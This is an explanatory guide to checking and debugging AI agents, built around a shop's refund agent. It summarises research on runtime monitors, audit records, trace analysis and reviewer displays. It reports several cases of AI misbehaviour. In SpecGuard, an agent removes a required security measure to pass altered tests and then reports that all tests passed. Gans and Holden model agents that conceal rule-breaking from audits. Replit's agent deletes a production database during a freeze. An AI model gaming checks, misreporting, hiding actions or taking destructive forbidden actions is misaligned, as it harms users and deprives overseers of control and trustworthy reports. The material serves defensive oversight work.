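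The paper credits Phase A with most of the detection. When both phases were used, 27 detections came from Phase A alone, seven from Phase B alone and 186 from both. But Phase B started with Phase A's tests and was meant to add to them, and when each phase was used alone, Phase B did slightly better. Phase A is more clearly useful for exposing ambiguities. It raised at least one open question about the specification in 91.1% of runs.

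The two-phase verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs if a single failed test were enough to block release. Much of this was due to a bug in the researchers' test software, which ran tests that take parameters without supplying any, so those tests failed on every program. Fixing the bug reduces the number of blocked programs to eight and changes the main comparison to 11 faults to none. Some of the remaining tests required behaviour that the specification leaves open. A team that uses such a verifier needs someone to look at each failure before acting on it. The study also doesn't show how often the verifier would have stopped a bad program, because it had no bad programs to test.

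### When the task and its tests disagree

Tests can also contradict the specification, through a mistake or because somebody has tampered with them. A coding agent that has to pass such tests may break the code to do so. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows an agent that removed a security measure the task required it to keep, because an altered test required the removal. The agent then reported that all tests passed. The paper's program, also called SpecGuard, looks for such conflicts before a coding agent starts.

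1. One model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.
2. Another run of the model translates the tests into Lean without judging them.
3. A third run writes a connector, which matches each test's inputs to those of the specification.
4. Lean checks whether the specification gives the result that each test demands.

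If it doesn't, Lean can prove

¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*),

which means that no implementation *f* satisfies both. Suppose a developer at the shop has written a test that expects a refund for an order that is confirmed but not returned. The specification gives "don't pay" for that input and the test demands "pay", and no program can do both. The proof is only a calculation, because the specification can be run and the test contains definite values.

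The difficult part is the translation, because the proof applies to the real task only if the Lean versions are faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 successful proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. They also examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the connector and none to Lean's checking.

They tested SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. For comparison, they asked a model to judge each task directly and took the majority of five verdicts. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol:

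| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% (51.1% with a proof) | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | none |
| False alarms on the unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The paper emphasises that SpecGuard missed just over a fifth as many conflicts as the judge. It missed fewer because it left some tasks inconclusive; the judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantages are that it rarely clears a conflicted task and that anyone can recheck its proofs. A team that held back the inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks and about 24% of the sound ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts.

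Altered tests may be easier to detect than natural mistakes, so Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from GitHub. SpecGuard found nine of them, eight with a proof. It missed one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

SpecGuard handles behaviour that can be written as "this input gives this output". The refund rule concerns the order of events, so the shop would have to treat the order's history as the input. SpecGuard also assumes that the task description is correct, and it can compare only existing tests. The shop's three original tests fully agree with the refund rule, but none of them includes a request for the escalation agent to pay.

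## Check recorded runs against the design

Testers can only test situations they have thought of. Once the shop's agent deals with real customers, its traces also record situations that nobody planned, and a checker can compare each trace with the schema. The checker can do this after the run, or during it if a program follows the events and can stop a bad action in time. Both methods depend on what the shop has recorded.

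### What to record

A list of tool calls can show that a refund came before a return, but not why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. It also asks for the reasoning behind decisions, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. To compare runs from different weeks, the shop needs the version of every component as well. For a refund by the escalation agent, the record might look like this:

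| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and the handoff from the main agent |
| Context | Everything the model received, including instructions, conversation and stored notes |
| Options | The tools on offer: fetch order, notify a person, refund |
| Action | Refund 127 for order 4821 |
| Result | The payment provider's reply and reference number |
| Versions | Model, prompts, tool code, framework and settings |

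The "Options" row would reveal the Escalate fault in every run that reaches the escalation agent, even if the model never calls the refund tool. In a BDI agent, the options are the plans that the interpreter found applicable. An LLM agent's harness can record the tools it offered the model, but the model's reasons are harder to recover because its written explanation of a choice may not describe what produced the choice.

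If the same request leads to a refund one week and a refusal the next, a reviewer needs the recorded versions to tell whether someone edited a prompt or the model's replies varied. The shop should also log the calls its software blocked, since these show what the agent would have done without the block.

### The Tracing Method

Designers describe an agent in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, but a Java or C++ program consists of variables, classes and loops. Lam and Barber (2005), in *Debugging Agent Behavior in an Implemented Agent System*, present a way to translate what the program did back into the designers' terms. Their Tracing Method has four steps:

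1. **Add logging code.** A developer inserts a line wherever the program changes a belief or goal, forms an intention, performs an action, sends or receives a message, or registers an outside event. Each kind of entry has a few fixed fields. For a belief, they are the agent, the subject and the value.
2. **Run the agent.** The accompanying Tracer tool collects the entries, together with the time and the place in the source code that produced each one.
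3. **Interpret the log.** Rules connect the entries into a graph. If a belief follows a message with the same subject and value, for example, an arrow runs from the message to the belief. If an intention lists that belief among its grounds, another arrow runs from the belief to the intention.
4. **Compare.** A person checks the graph against the expected behaviour.

A mismatch doesn't always mean the code is wrong. The logging code may be missing or in the wrong place, or the agent's behaviour may vary so much that the developers need more runs. The expected behaviour may also be wrong, in which case they should correct the design.

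Lam and Barber demonstrated the method on a simulation in which three agents, each controlling a drone, tracked fifteen moving targets. The agents shared which targets they preferred and which they had committed to. The log of one agent, Bot15, showed no scans in time steps 3 and 6, and two scans each in steps 4 and 7. The simulation was running faster than the agent, so the agent missed scans and then made up for them in the next step. The second scan was useless because the simulation supplied new data only once per step. A test that checked only whether the drones found their targets would have passed, but the extra scans could slow down a larger group.

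The graph can also correct a misreading of the log. Bot15 flew to target 13 in step 14, and the graph traces that flight to an intention from step 2, before any message arrived. Someone reading the log entries in order might assume that the messages other agents sent before the flight had influenced it.

These arrows are only as accurate as the rules. The tool links each entry to the most recent earlier one that fits, so if two messages carried the same information, it links to the later message even if the agent used the earlier one. An arrow shows that two entries match and come in the right order, but not that the first caused the second. To test that, a developer can repeat the run without the first entry.

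The rules also record what the user thinks the agent does. Lam and Barber use them this way in *Automated Interpretation of Agent Behaviour* (2006) so that the tool can report where the user's understanding differs from the observed behaviour and how to correct that understanding. The shop could write a rule that connects every refund to the latest "received" result and the latest confirmation for the same order. In a run that goes from Escalate to Refund, the refund would have neither connection. The graph of an earlier version of the drone agent had unconnected entries like this, which Lam and Barber treat as signs of a possible bug or a missing rule.

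The demonstration is modest evidence because it covers only one simulation and agents from the researchers' own laboratory. But one of the two researchers added the logging code without knowing the program well, after asking its developer only general questions. This suggests that the method doesn't require reading the source in detail.

### Blocking an action during the run

The Tracing Method explains a wrong refund after the money has gone. A runtime monitor follows a run as it happens and reports or blocks violations of the specification. Barke and Murali show how one would handle the refund of 127 for order 4821. The monitor keeps a list of facts that the run has established and a list of obligations that the agent still has to meet. They spell out both lists after step 2, and the other rows here fill in what that implies:

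| Step | Proposed call | Decision | Facts and obligations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the order's details | Allow | Facts: the customer has logged in, the order exists |
| 2 | Check the return policy | Allow | New fact: the goods are "not shipped". Obligation: verify the return before any refund |
| 3 | Refund 127 | Block | No change, because no payment took place |
| 4 | Request confirmation of the return | Allow | The obligation remains until a result shows "received" |

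A format check would accept the call in step 3 because it names a real tool and a real order. The monitor blocks the call because the refund requires the return status "received" and the actual status is "not shipped". The agent then changes its plan and asks about the return. If the customer says the parcel is on its way, that shouldn't meet the obligation, because the shop uses only the warehouse's answer to decide whether a return counts as "received".

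For actions with serious consequences, Barke and Murali want the monitor to check that the required events appear in the trace, not only that the current state contains the right facts. Suppose the agent's memory contains "confirmed" from an earlier conversation about the same order. The customer hasn't confirmed anything in this run, so the obligation to obtain a confirmation should still be pending.

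A monitor is useful only if every relevant call passes through it. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the documented rules of agent skills, therefore uses a reference monitor, a trusted component that the agent can't bypass. If the shop put its monitor inside the main agent's code, the escalation agent's refund would never reach it. The monitor would block that refund too if it were directly in front of the refund tool. *VIGIL* makes each decision with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. When they can't, the solver returns a group of conflicting conditions, which *VIGIL* uses to identify the call at fault.

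The right response to a violation depends on whether anyone can undo it. After blocking a refund, the system can still ask for missing evidence or try another plan. After a payment or a leaked password, Barke and Murali recommend that the system abort, restart or escalate. In the shop's faulty version, escalating would pass the case to the agent with the unguarded refund tool, which is another reason to monitor both agents.

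### Expired evidence and limits on the whole run

A fact that an agent learns can become false before the agent acts on it. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that checks a person's calendar early in a conversation and books a meeting much later, when the person may no longer be free. They propose that the monitor store the source and time of each fact and require a new check if the fact is too old or a later event contradicts it.

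A return that the shop's warehouse recorded on Monday is probably still valid on Thursday, but a customer may have withdrawn a confirmation in the meantime. The specification has to set a lifetime for each kind of fact, because the monitor can't work one out from the trace. One rule that Barke and Murali collect from other work ties a confirmation to a single action. The system issues a token (a unique code) with each request for confirmation, and the later call must include that token. Each token works only once, so the agent can't use one confirmation for two refunds.

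Other rules apply to the whole run. An agent can make several purchases that are each within the rules but together exceed the customer's budget, or book meetings that are each possible but overlap. Suppose the shop allows partial refunds and a customer paid 127 for an order. The agent refunds 60, then 50, then proposes another 40. Each amount is below 127, but the total would be 150, so a monitor that compares each refund only with the price would allow all three. To reject the last refund, the monitor has to store the total refunded so far, which is 110.

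The monitor must also keep the total from one conversation to the next. If it starts from zero in every run, the customer can ask for 60 today and 100 tomorrow, and neither trace will contain a violation.

### How well enforcement works

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues tested on simulated retail tasks, can check a tool call while the model is still generating it. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C gives the model feedback to steer it towards a permitted call. The researchers guarantee that Agent-C detects every call that violates the formal rules, which is consistent with the 100% conformance in their tests.

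Conformance does not measure how much time the checks add or how many proper actions they block. A monitor can block many proper actions even when its false alarms seem rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests, of which 50 are improper, and a monitor blocks all 50 along with 1% of the rest. It then refuses about 100 customers who should have been paid, and two thirds of its blocks are mistakes.

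One way to estimate both errors is to replay old runs through the monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) does this with recorded runs from two collections of security tests, AgentDojo and STAC, to find out whether monitors detect harmful sequences of calls and how much precision they lose in doing so. Every monitor and policy receives the same recorded behaviour, so the model's randomness can't affect the comparison. The study also examines whether the recordings contain enough history to judge the rules, which this method requires.

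Replay can't show how an agent would respond to a block, because the recorded agent carries on as if the call had gone through. The shop would have to run the agent with a test payment account to see how it responds and to time the checks.

### Finding the cause of a failed run

When a run fails, its trace may contain many oddities that had nothing to do with the outcome. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that diagnostic tools often call errors. An anomaly is a visible irregularity, such as a repeated tool call. A failure is the bad result, and an error is a departure from proper procedure that helped cause it.

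The program CEG-Agent uses a language model to build a causal error graph from a trace. It divides the trace into events, each with the agent's reasoning, action and observation. It then identifies the failure, proposes errors and connects them with arrows labelled "causes", "amplifies" or "contributes to". Every error must belong to a specific event and have a path to a failure. The program keeps anomalies in the graph but leaves them out of the causal explanation. It also estimates whether fixing each error alone would have prevented the failure.

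In a run with the Escalate fault, the failure is a refund for goods that haven't been returned, and the error is the escalation agent's call to the refund tool. A second lookup of the order would be an anomaly. The defect is in the tool list, which isn't an event in the trace, so a developer can use the graph to find the bad call but not the line of code that needs changing.

Yang and colleagues tested the program on 100 failed runs of GLM-4.6, a language model, on web research, customer service and programming tasks. One AI system drafted each reference graph, another reviewed it, and two then revised it until neither had objections. The researchers started with 150 runs and dropped the 50 on which the AI systems didn't agree, which may have been the harder ones. Eight human experts diagnosed the same 100 runs, and the AI-made graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 for similarity to theirs.

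The relaxed score in the next table gives credit for similar wording and partial matches, while the exact score requires errors to match in both event and type. The comparison systems are general coding agents that received the division into events in advance:

| System | Model | Relaxed score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEG-Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.6 | 20.5 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6 | 19.3 |
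| CEG-Agent | GPT-5.5 | 46.5 | 16.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 32.9 | 10.4 |

The special procedure helped GPT-5.5 much more than Claude. Causal links between errors were the weakest part, with exact scores of 2.0 and 1.5 for the two versions of CEG-Agent. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also helped to produce the reference graphs, which could favour systems that use those models. A developer can use such a graph to find places to look, but shouldn't rely on its causal links.

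Yang and colleagues also had agents retry the failed tasks with different hints, which they took from the reference graphs and not from CEG-Agent's own output. Converted from percentages, the numbers of successful retries were:

| Hint | Customer service (36 tasks) | Web research (29) | Programming (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general request to try again | 28 | 2 | 5 |
| What the failure was | 33 | 3 | 6 |
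| Which errors caused it | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Only the errors most worth fixing | 30 | 5 | 3 |

In customer service, most of the failures disappeared on a second attempt without any diagnosis. Naming the failure helped more than explaining its causes. Each difference amounts to only a few tasks, and the researchers call the results directional. For the shop, a successful retry would be poor evidence of a repair, because the tool list would not have changed.

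### Records that the agent can change

All these methods assume that the trace is accurate. In an October 2026 working paper, which Market Business News summarises, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study what happens when an agent can hide its actions. Their paper presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure real agents. In the model, a provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can stay within its authority, or break the rules and spend effort hiding it.

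In the model, more frequent inspection deters some violations but gives agents that still break the rules a stronger reason to hide what they did. A fall in detected violations could therefore mean better behaviour or better concealment. Occasional random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions the provider will audit, and the penalties are large enough.

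A simplified calculation shows why the evidence matters so much. Let *p* be the chance of an audit, *s* the chance that the evidence survives, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from breaking the rule. An agent that weighs only these amounts is deterred if

*p* · *s* · *F* > *g*.

With *p* = 2% and *g* = 1, the penalty must exceed 50 if the evidence always survives, and 5,000 if it survives in one case out of a hundred. If the agent can always erase the evidence, no penalty is large enough. A language model may or may not respond to penalties this way, depending on its training, but the shop can protect its records either way.

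*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a related argument that doesn't depend on incentives. Suppose an agent sends four emails but logs only three. Its log may be identical to the log of an agent that sent only those three, so any check based only on the log must give the same result for both agents. A signature doesn't help, because an agent can sign an incomplete log. If all emails had to pass through a gateway that the agent doesn't control, the gateway would record the fourth email, which would distinguish the two cases.

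Chaining the entries, so that each contains a hash of the one before, can expose later changes to the log but not an event that the agent never wrote down. For refunds, the shop already has an independent record in the payment provider's statement. It can compute

*unexplained* = refunds on the statement − refunds in the agent's log,

and investigate anything left over. The approvals need the same protection. If the agent writes "customer confirmed" into its own log, the shop should be able to find the customer's message in a system that the agent can't edit.

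### Runs that never happened

A trace with no violations is evidence only about the run it records. Lam and Barber analyze only the scenarios that the developers execute. This avoids the huge number of states that a model checker may face, but leaves every other scenario unexamined. A checker can also miss violations in the recorded run. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which condenses traces into ledgers that later checks can reuse, warns that finding no violation in a ledger doesn't prove that the agent complied. It recommends keeping the raw traces because later checks couldn't otherwise recover facts missing from the ledger.

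Suppose the shop has 10,000 clean traces from one month, and 40 of them reach the escalation agent. The other 9,960 provide no evidence about how that agent behaves. The 40 may not include a customer who angrily demands the money at once, and that could be when the model calls the refund tool. Counting how often the traces take each transition would at least show the shop where it has little evidence. The count for the transition from Escalate to Refund would be zero whether or not the escalation agent had a refund tool, so the shop has to look at the agent's tool list to find out if it has one.

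## Show a reviewer why the agent acted

A trace can contain everything a reviewer needs and still be too long to read. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study of software development agents in which average use per run ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), depending on the agent. Some displays deal with this by drawing the agent's plan and marking the parts in use. Others let a person pause the agent before a decision or ask questions about a particular action.

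### Watching the plan while the agent runs

*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes ABOD3, an editor that draws a robot's plan as a graph. It works with reactive plans, in which the robot keeps checking its sensors and acts on whichever part of the plan applies. The graph includes broad elements, called drives and competences, and the individual actions that carry them out.

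While the robot runs, its planner notifies ABOD3 each time it calls a plan element. The element flashes when called and glows according to the number of calls. It dims over an interval set by the user if no new calls arrive. The fading helps because a reactive plan can make thousands of calls a minute, too many to follow one by one. ABOD3 also displays sensor readings and progress towards a goal, and can play a video of the robot alongside the recorded log of the same run.

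Users can hide parts of the plan to avoid being overloaded. A developer may need the raw sensor values, but Theodorou and colleagues cite a study in which people without technical training neither understood nor remembered such information. Non-technical users might do better seeing only the drives and competences.

Unlike a trace, a display of the whole plan includes actions that the agent has never taken. If the shop's escalation agent had a reactive plan with a refund in it, the refund would be on the screen from the start, dim but visible. A reviewer who hid the escalation branch to save space would no longer see it. The glow also draws attention to frequent events, so a single wrong refund among thousands of order lookups would flash once and fade.

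The same group used an early version of ABOD3 in experiments on how well people understood what a robot was doing and why. The robot did not look human. Theodorou and colleagues report a "marked improvement" in the accuracy of people's understanding when they also saw the display, regardless of their background. The paper does not give the number of participants, a measure of accuracy or the size of the improvement, so it is hard to judge how strong the result is. The result also concerns how well observers understood the robot, and an observer can describe a plan correctly without noticing that it is wrong.

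For an LLM agent, the shop could draw a graph of the agents and tools and highlight each connection as the agent uses it. The display would contain customers' messages and payment details. Theodorou and colleagues warn that data made available for inspection can also attract attackers.

### Stopping a BDI agent at a decision

In ordinary software, a programmer can set a breakpoint, where the program pauses, and then continue one step at a time. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017) explain in *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs* that pausing at lines of code is not enough for a BDI agent, because some of what the interpreter does in each cycle has no corresponding line in the agent's program. For example, no line tells the refund agent to check for messages. If a customer's message withdraws a confirmation, the interpreter may remove the belief "confirmed" between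 two lines, and someone stepping from line to line would see the refund plan stop applying without seeing why.

Existing tools had the opposite weakness. Koeman and colleagues reviewed seven agent platforms, including Jason and GOAL. Most of their debuggers could pause at points in the decision cycle, but none connected those points to the lines of the agent's program. The new debugger combines the two:

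| Type of breakpoint | Where the agent pauses | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code-based | Where the program checks or changes beliefs or goals, or enters a module | The condition received(Order) in the refund plan |
| Cycle-based | At an event in the cycle that has no fixed place in the program | The interpreter drops the goal "order refunded" because the agent now believes it has refunded the order |

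When both would show the same state, the debugger pauses at the code so that the user can see the relevant line. The user can then step into a rule, over it to the next one, or out to the level above. Because the interpreter can jump to a distant part of the program, the debugger also displays the reason for the jump, such as the action the agent has just selected.

In GOAL, dropping an achieved goal is the only cycle event without a place in the code. Jason needs more breakpoints for such events, because its interpreter also selects the next event, plan and intention. Pausing at plan selection would help with the shop's two plans for settling an order, "check the warehouse" and "hand over to a person". The reviewer would see that both plans apply and which one the interpreter picks, which they couldn't tell from either plan's line of code. Koeman and colleagues designed the debugger for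 both languages but built it only for GOAL.

More than 200 first-year students used it in pairs for six weeks to program a team of agents, and 94 pairs answered a questionnaire. They spent about a quarter of their programming time in the debugger. On average, they rated its effectiveness 3.2 out of 5, and they ranked stepping and inspection of the agent's state as its most useful features.

The researchers conclude that agent programmers prefer this debugger to one that follows only the decision cycle. The evidence for this is thin, because the study had no comparison group and the researchers did not ask the students to compare the two debuggers. They also did not count the faults the students found. They list the time needed to find a bug and the number of faults left in the program as measures for future work.

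### Stepping through an LLM agent

AgentStepper applies breakpoints to LLM agents that write software. Stepping through such an agent's own code would mostly show technical details, such as how it contacts the model, so Hutter and Pradel place the breakpoints before and after each model query and each tool call. They added them to three existing agents, each of which needed five to seven calls to AgentStepper and about 40 changed lines of code.

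AgentStepper shows two conversations side by side, one between the agent's program and the model, and one between the program and the tools. A language model summarises each message in a sentence, and the user can open the full text. After every tool call, AgentStepper saves the state of the code the agent is working on, so the user can see what that call changed.

At a breakpoint, the user can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or the tool's result before the agent continues. The shop could use this to look for the Escalate fault in a test account. A developer would pause the run after the escalation agent's model replies, replace "notify a person" with a refund, and let it continue. If the harness pays the refund, nothing outside the model prevents it.

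Hutter and Pradel tested the display with twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper and six read the logs in an ordinary code editor. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one recorded run, and 12 minutes to find the bug that had made the agent fail in each of two other runs. The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user from the bug tasks because of prior experience with the agents.

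| Measure | Logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Found the bug in RepairAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the bug in ExecutionAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The results on the bugs are promising but uncertain. The paper reports a statistically significant difference on each bug task, which seems doubtful with only eleven participants. For each bug, four participants succeeded. If the display made no difference, three or more of those four would still be AgentStepper users about one time in five. Both groups also worked from recorded runs, so the study is better evidence about the display than about pausing an agent or editing its messages.

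In one of the bugs, RepairAgent's tool reported success, but the intended change never reached the code. AgentStepper's record of the code after each call made the discrepancy easy to see. For a refund, the equivalent would be to show the payment provider's record next to the refund tool's reply.

### Tracing an answer from an action to a belief

A reviewer often starts by asking why the agent took one puzzling action. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for answering such questions about BDI agents. The interpreter records events such as creating an intention, selecting a plan and executing an action. Fixed rules then link each event to the earlier events that explain it.

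To see how this works, suppose the Escalate fault is in these two plans of a BDI escalation agent:

```
+escalated(Order) : true <- !close_case(Order).
+!close_case(Order) : escalated(Order)
    <- notify_person(Order); refund(Order).
```

A new escalation gives the agent the goal of closing the case, and the second plan pursues that goal by notifying a person and paying the customer. A simplified trace for order 4821 might be:

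| Step | Event in intention 7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent perceives the escalation, which creates the intention |
| 2 | It selects the first plan |
| 3 | It adds the goal close_case(4821) |
| 4 | It finds that the second plan's condition holds, and selects that plan |
| 5 | It notifies a person |
| 6 | It refunds the order |

The reviewer asks why the agent refunded order 4821, and the method works backwards:

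1. **From the action to the plan.** It looks for the most recent plan selection in intention 7 that includes the refund, and finds step 4.
2. **From the plan to its reasons.** The agent selected this plan because it had the goal of closing the case (step 3) and believed that the order had been escalated.
3. **From the goal to an earlier plan.** The goal came from the first plan (step 2), which the escalation triggered.
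4. **From the belief to its source.** The belief came from something the agent perceived (step 1), so the explanation ends there.

The default answer stops after the second of these, and the reviewer can click on a belief or goal to continue. The intention's number keeps the explanation from including a plan for another order that the agent was handling at the same time. The interpreter records which plan and intention an action belongs to. This is firmer evidence than the arrows in Lam and Barber's Tracing Method, which connect log entries by matching their contents.

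The answer contains no mention of a return or a confirmation, so a reviewer who knows the refund rule will see that both guards are missing. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule may accept "The agent was closing an escalated case" as a good reason. The method explains what the agent did according to its program, and the reviewer has to compare that with the specification.

The more direct question would be why the agent didn't wait for the return. Koeman and colleagues leave such "why not" questions to future work. Answering them would require examining plans the agent didn't select, or steps that failed.

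The wording of an answer can also mislead. To make answers readable, a developer writes a dictionary that turns terms in the program into ordinary phrases. If the shop's dictionary translates received(Order) as "the goods are back in the warehouse", a reviewer will read that the goods are back even when a courier has only scanned the parcel at the customer's door. The dictionary therefore needs the same checking as a tool description.

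The researchers tried the method on tutorial programs and on a prototype agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The aircraft agent's developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to operators, but there has been no formal evaluation.

For an LLM agent, the method can trace a refund back to the model's reply and the tools it could use, but it has no rule that explains why the model produced that reply. The shop can ask the model, but the reason it gives may not be true.

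The three approaches therefore differ in how well they reveal the Escalate fault:

| Display | If the escalation agent pays | If it has never paid |
|---|---|---|
| Live plan | The refund flashes briefly | The refund is visible but dim |
| Stepping | The reviewer can pause before the payment | The reviewer can force a refund request and see what happens |
| Why-questions | The answer names the plan and its condition | There is no refund to ask about |

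### Several agents and long runs

Students in the GOAL study ranked having multiple agents as the aspect of agent programming that made debugging hardest. When they paused one agent, the others kept working, so the run could turn out differently from one without a pause. The shop would have the same problem if a customer withdrew a confirmation while a developer had the refund agent paused. The shop should step through agents in a test environment where the customer and the warehouse can pause too, and use recordings to examine live cases.

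Inspecting agents one at a time also makes it hard to compare their information. In *The Requirement Gatherers' Approach to the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest Scenario*, Vezina and Esfandiari (2020) describe a team of Jason agents that had to collect blocks and join them on a grid. Each agent could see only a small area, received positions relative to itself, and couldn't identify the teammates it saw. Two agents could therefore perceive the same block at different coordinates. The researchers built a separate visualisation tool, which they say helped significantly when used with the standard debugging tools. A display grouped by customer order might help the shop in the same way, because it would show the main agent's "return not received" next to the escalation agent's refund.

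In a long run, a reviewer may not know which action to ask about. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for agents that repair software, which divides a run into thoughts, actions and results and draws them as a graph. Labels on the connections describe how the items relate, such as when an action repeats the previous one or a thought misinterprets the result before it. If the warehouse tool returned "not shipped" and the refund agent's next thought was "the goods are back", that connection would get the label "misinterpretation". A reviewer could then filter a long graph for such connections.

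People have to assign the labels, which is slow. In earlier work that Sajadi and colleagues cite, researchers labelled about 14,000 pairs of items from 120 runs, and the first round took months. A reviewer who has read a run closely enough to label it has probably already noticed the misinterpretation, so the graph is more useful to the next reader, or to someone comparing many labelled runs.

Five researchers tried TraceView and answered a survey. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for whether it was more efficient than raw logs and 4 for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing, though one person gave the graph a 1. The study was meant to gather feedback on the design and did not test whether participants found faults.

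Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, discuss research agents that may work for hours while nobody watches. In their example, an agent reads more than 120 papers, runs 46 experiments and writes 166 reports. Along the way it narrows six families of models to two and chooses a scoring threshold that throws out partly correct answers. Either choice could change the conclusion, but a researcher who doesn't know about the threshold can't ask about it.

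Atlas therefore draws the run as a tree of decisions, including the directions the agent postponed or ruled out, and why. Each decision links to the papers, experiments and reports that came from it. The user can arrange these as a table, a timeline or a graph, depending on the question, and follow the links back from a result to the decision behind it.

Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat and a list of files. Both versions included the full transcript. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions more transparent and its results easier to understand, and that their workload was much lower. Feeling that they understood the runs better may not mean they would catch more bad decisions.

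### Relying on the agent's own account

A summary by the agent itself is the easiest display to build and the easiest for a reviewer to trust too much, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may describe the result as a success. Theodorou and colleagues discuss a similar problem with robots that alert people only when they detect something unusual in their own behaviour. They compare this to replacing one black box with another, because a robot may not recognise its own mistakes.

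A summary by a separate model can also hide a fault. AgentStepper instructs its summarising model to ignore repetitive text and focus on what has changed since the previous message. This makes a long run much easier to read. But if the escalation agent's prompt lists the refund tool every time, a summary that follows these instructions would omit the list, and the reviewer would have to open the full prompt to find it.

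The shop can reduce this danger by marking where each statement on the screen comes from. "The warehouse returned 'received' at 10:42" should look different from "The agent says that the goods are back". For a disputed refund, the reviewer could examine the warehouse result, the customer's message and the payment record, and reach a provisional judgement before reading the agent's explanation. The reviewer can then use the explanation to find anything they missed, without having relied on it to decide where to look.

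A display can also help people decide how far to trust the agent. Theodorou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received extra feedback about a system's failures became better at judging when to rely on it. In the shop, the display might show how often the model that interprets confirmations has been wrong on checked examples, next to its interpretation of "fine, whatever".

### Testing whether reviewers find more faults

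People can feel that they understand an agent's run better when they don't. In the AgentStepper study, the two groups scored almost the same on questions about a recorded run, but the AgentStepper users rated their own performance significantly better and the effort significantly lower. Less effort for about the same score is a benefit, but a survey alone would have suggested that these users understood the run much better.

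To test a display properly, the shop needs runs with known faults. It could plant faults in a test copy of the agent, record some runs with them and some without, and give the recordings to people who review refunds. Half the reviewers would use the display and half would use the ordinary records, with the same time limit. They would have to name any fault they found and point to the evidence for it, because a vague suspicion doesn't help anyone repair the agent.

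The shop should count false alarms as well as faults found, since a reviewer who flags every run will find every faulty one. The set of runs should also include faults that don't lead to a wrong payment in the recording, such as the escalation agent having access to a refund tool that it never uses.

Testing how much reviewers rely on explanations requires a separate comparison. Some reviewers could see a faulty run with a plausible but misleading explanation, such as "Refunded under the escalation procedure", while others see the same run without it. If fewer reviewers in the first group find the fault, the explanation is harmful, even if that group rates the display more highly. Asking all the reviewers how confident they are would show whether the explanation also makes them surer of wrong answers.

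Such a test needs more people than most of these studies had. If a display raised the share of reviewers who find a particular fault from 20% to 60%, the shop would need roughly 20 to 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a smaller improvement would take many more. A shop with only a few reviewers could have each review several runs with the display and several without, varying the order and never showing anyone the same run twice.

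## Judge an agent whose choices are made by a language model

When a reviewer asks why an LLM agent acted, the answers end at the model's reply, because no line of code explains that reply.

To write a reply, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, using the text in its input and billions of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted. The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply may be a call to the refund tool. No particular weight contains the refund rule, so a reviewer can't check for the rule by reading the weights.

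A proof can avoid this difficulty by assuming the model may choose any action, and a runtime monitor can block a bad call regardless of what produced it. But somebody still has to judge the model when a rule depends on how it interprets a message, or when only an instruction in the prompt tells it not to issue a refund too early.

### A sentence in a prompt is a request

Suppose the shop's prompt contains the sentence "Never issue a refund before the return has arrived and the customer has confirmed." The sentence becomes part of the model's input and may make an early refund much less likely, but not impossible. Other text in the input, such as a customer's third angry message, can make it more likely again. If a guard in code finds that the return is missing, the refund call fails, no matter how likely the model was to make it.

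In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had instructions to show all proposed changes before implementing them. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

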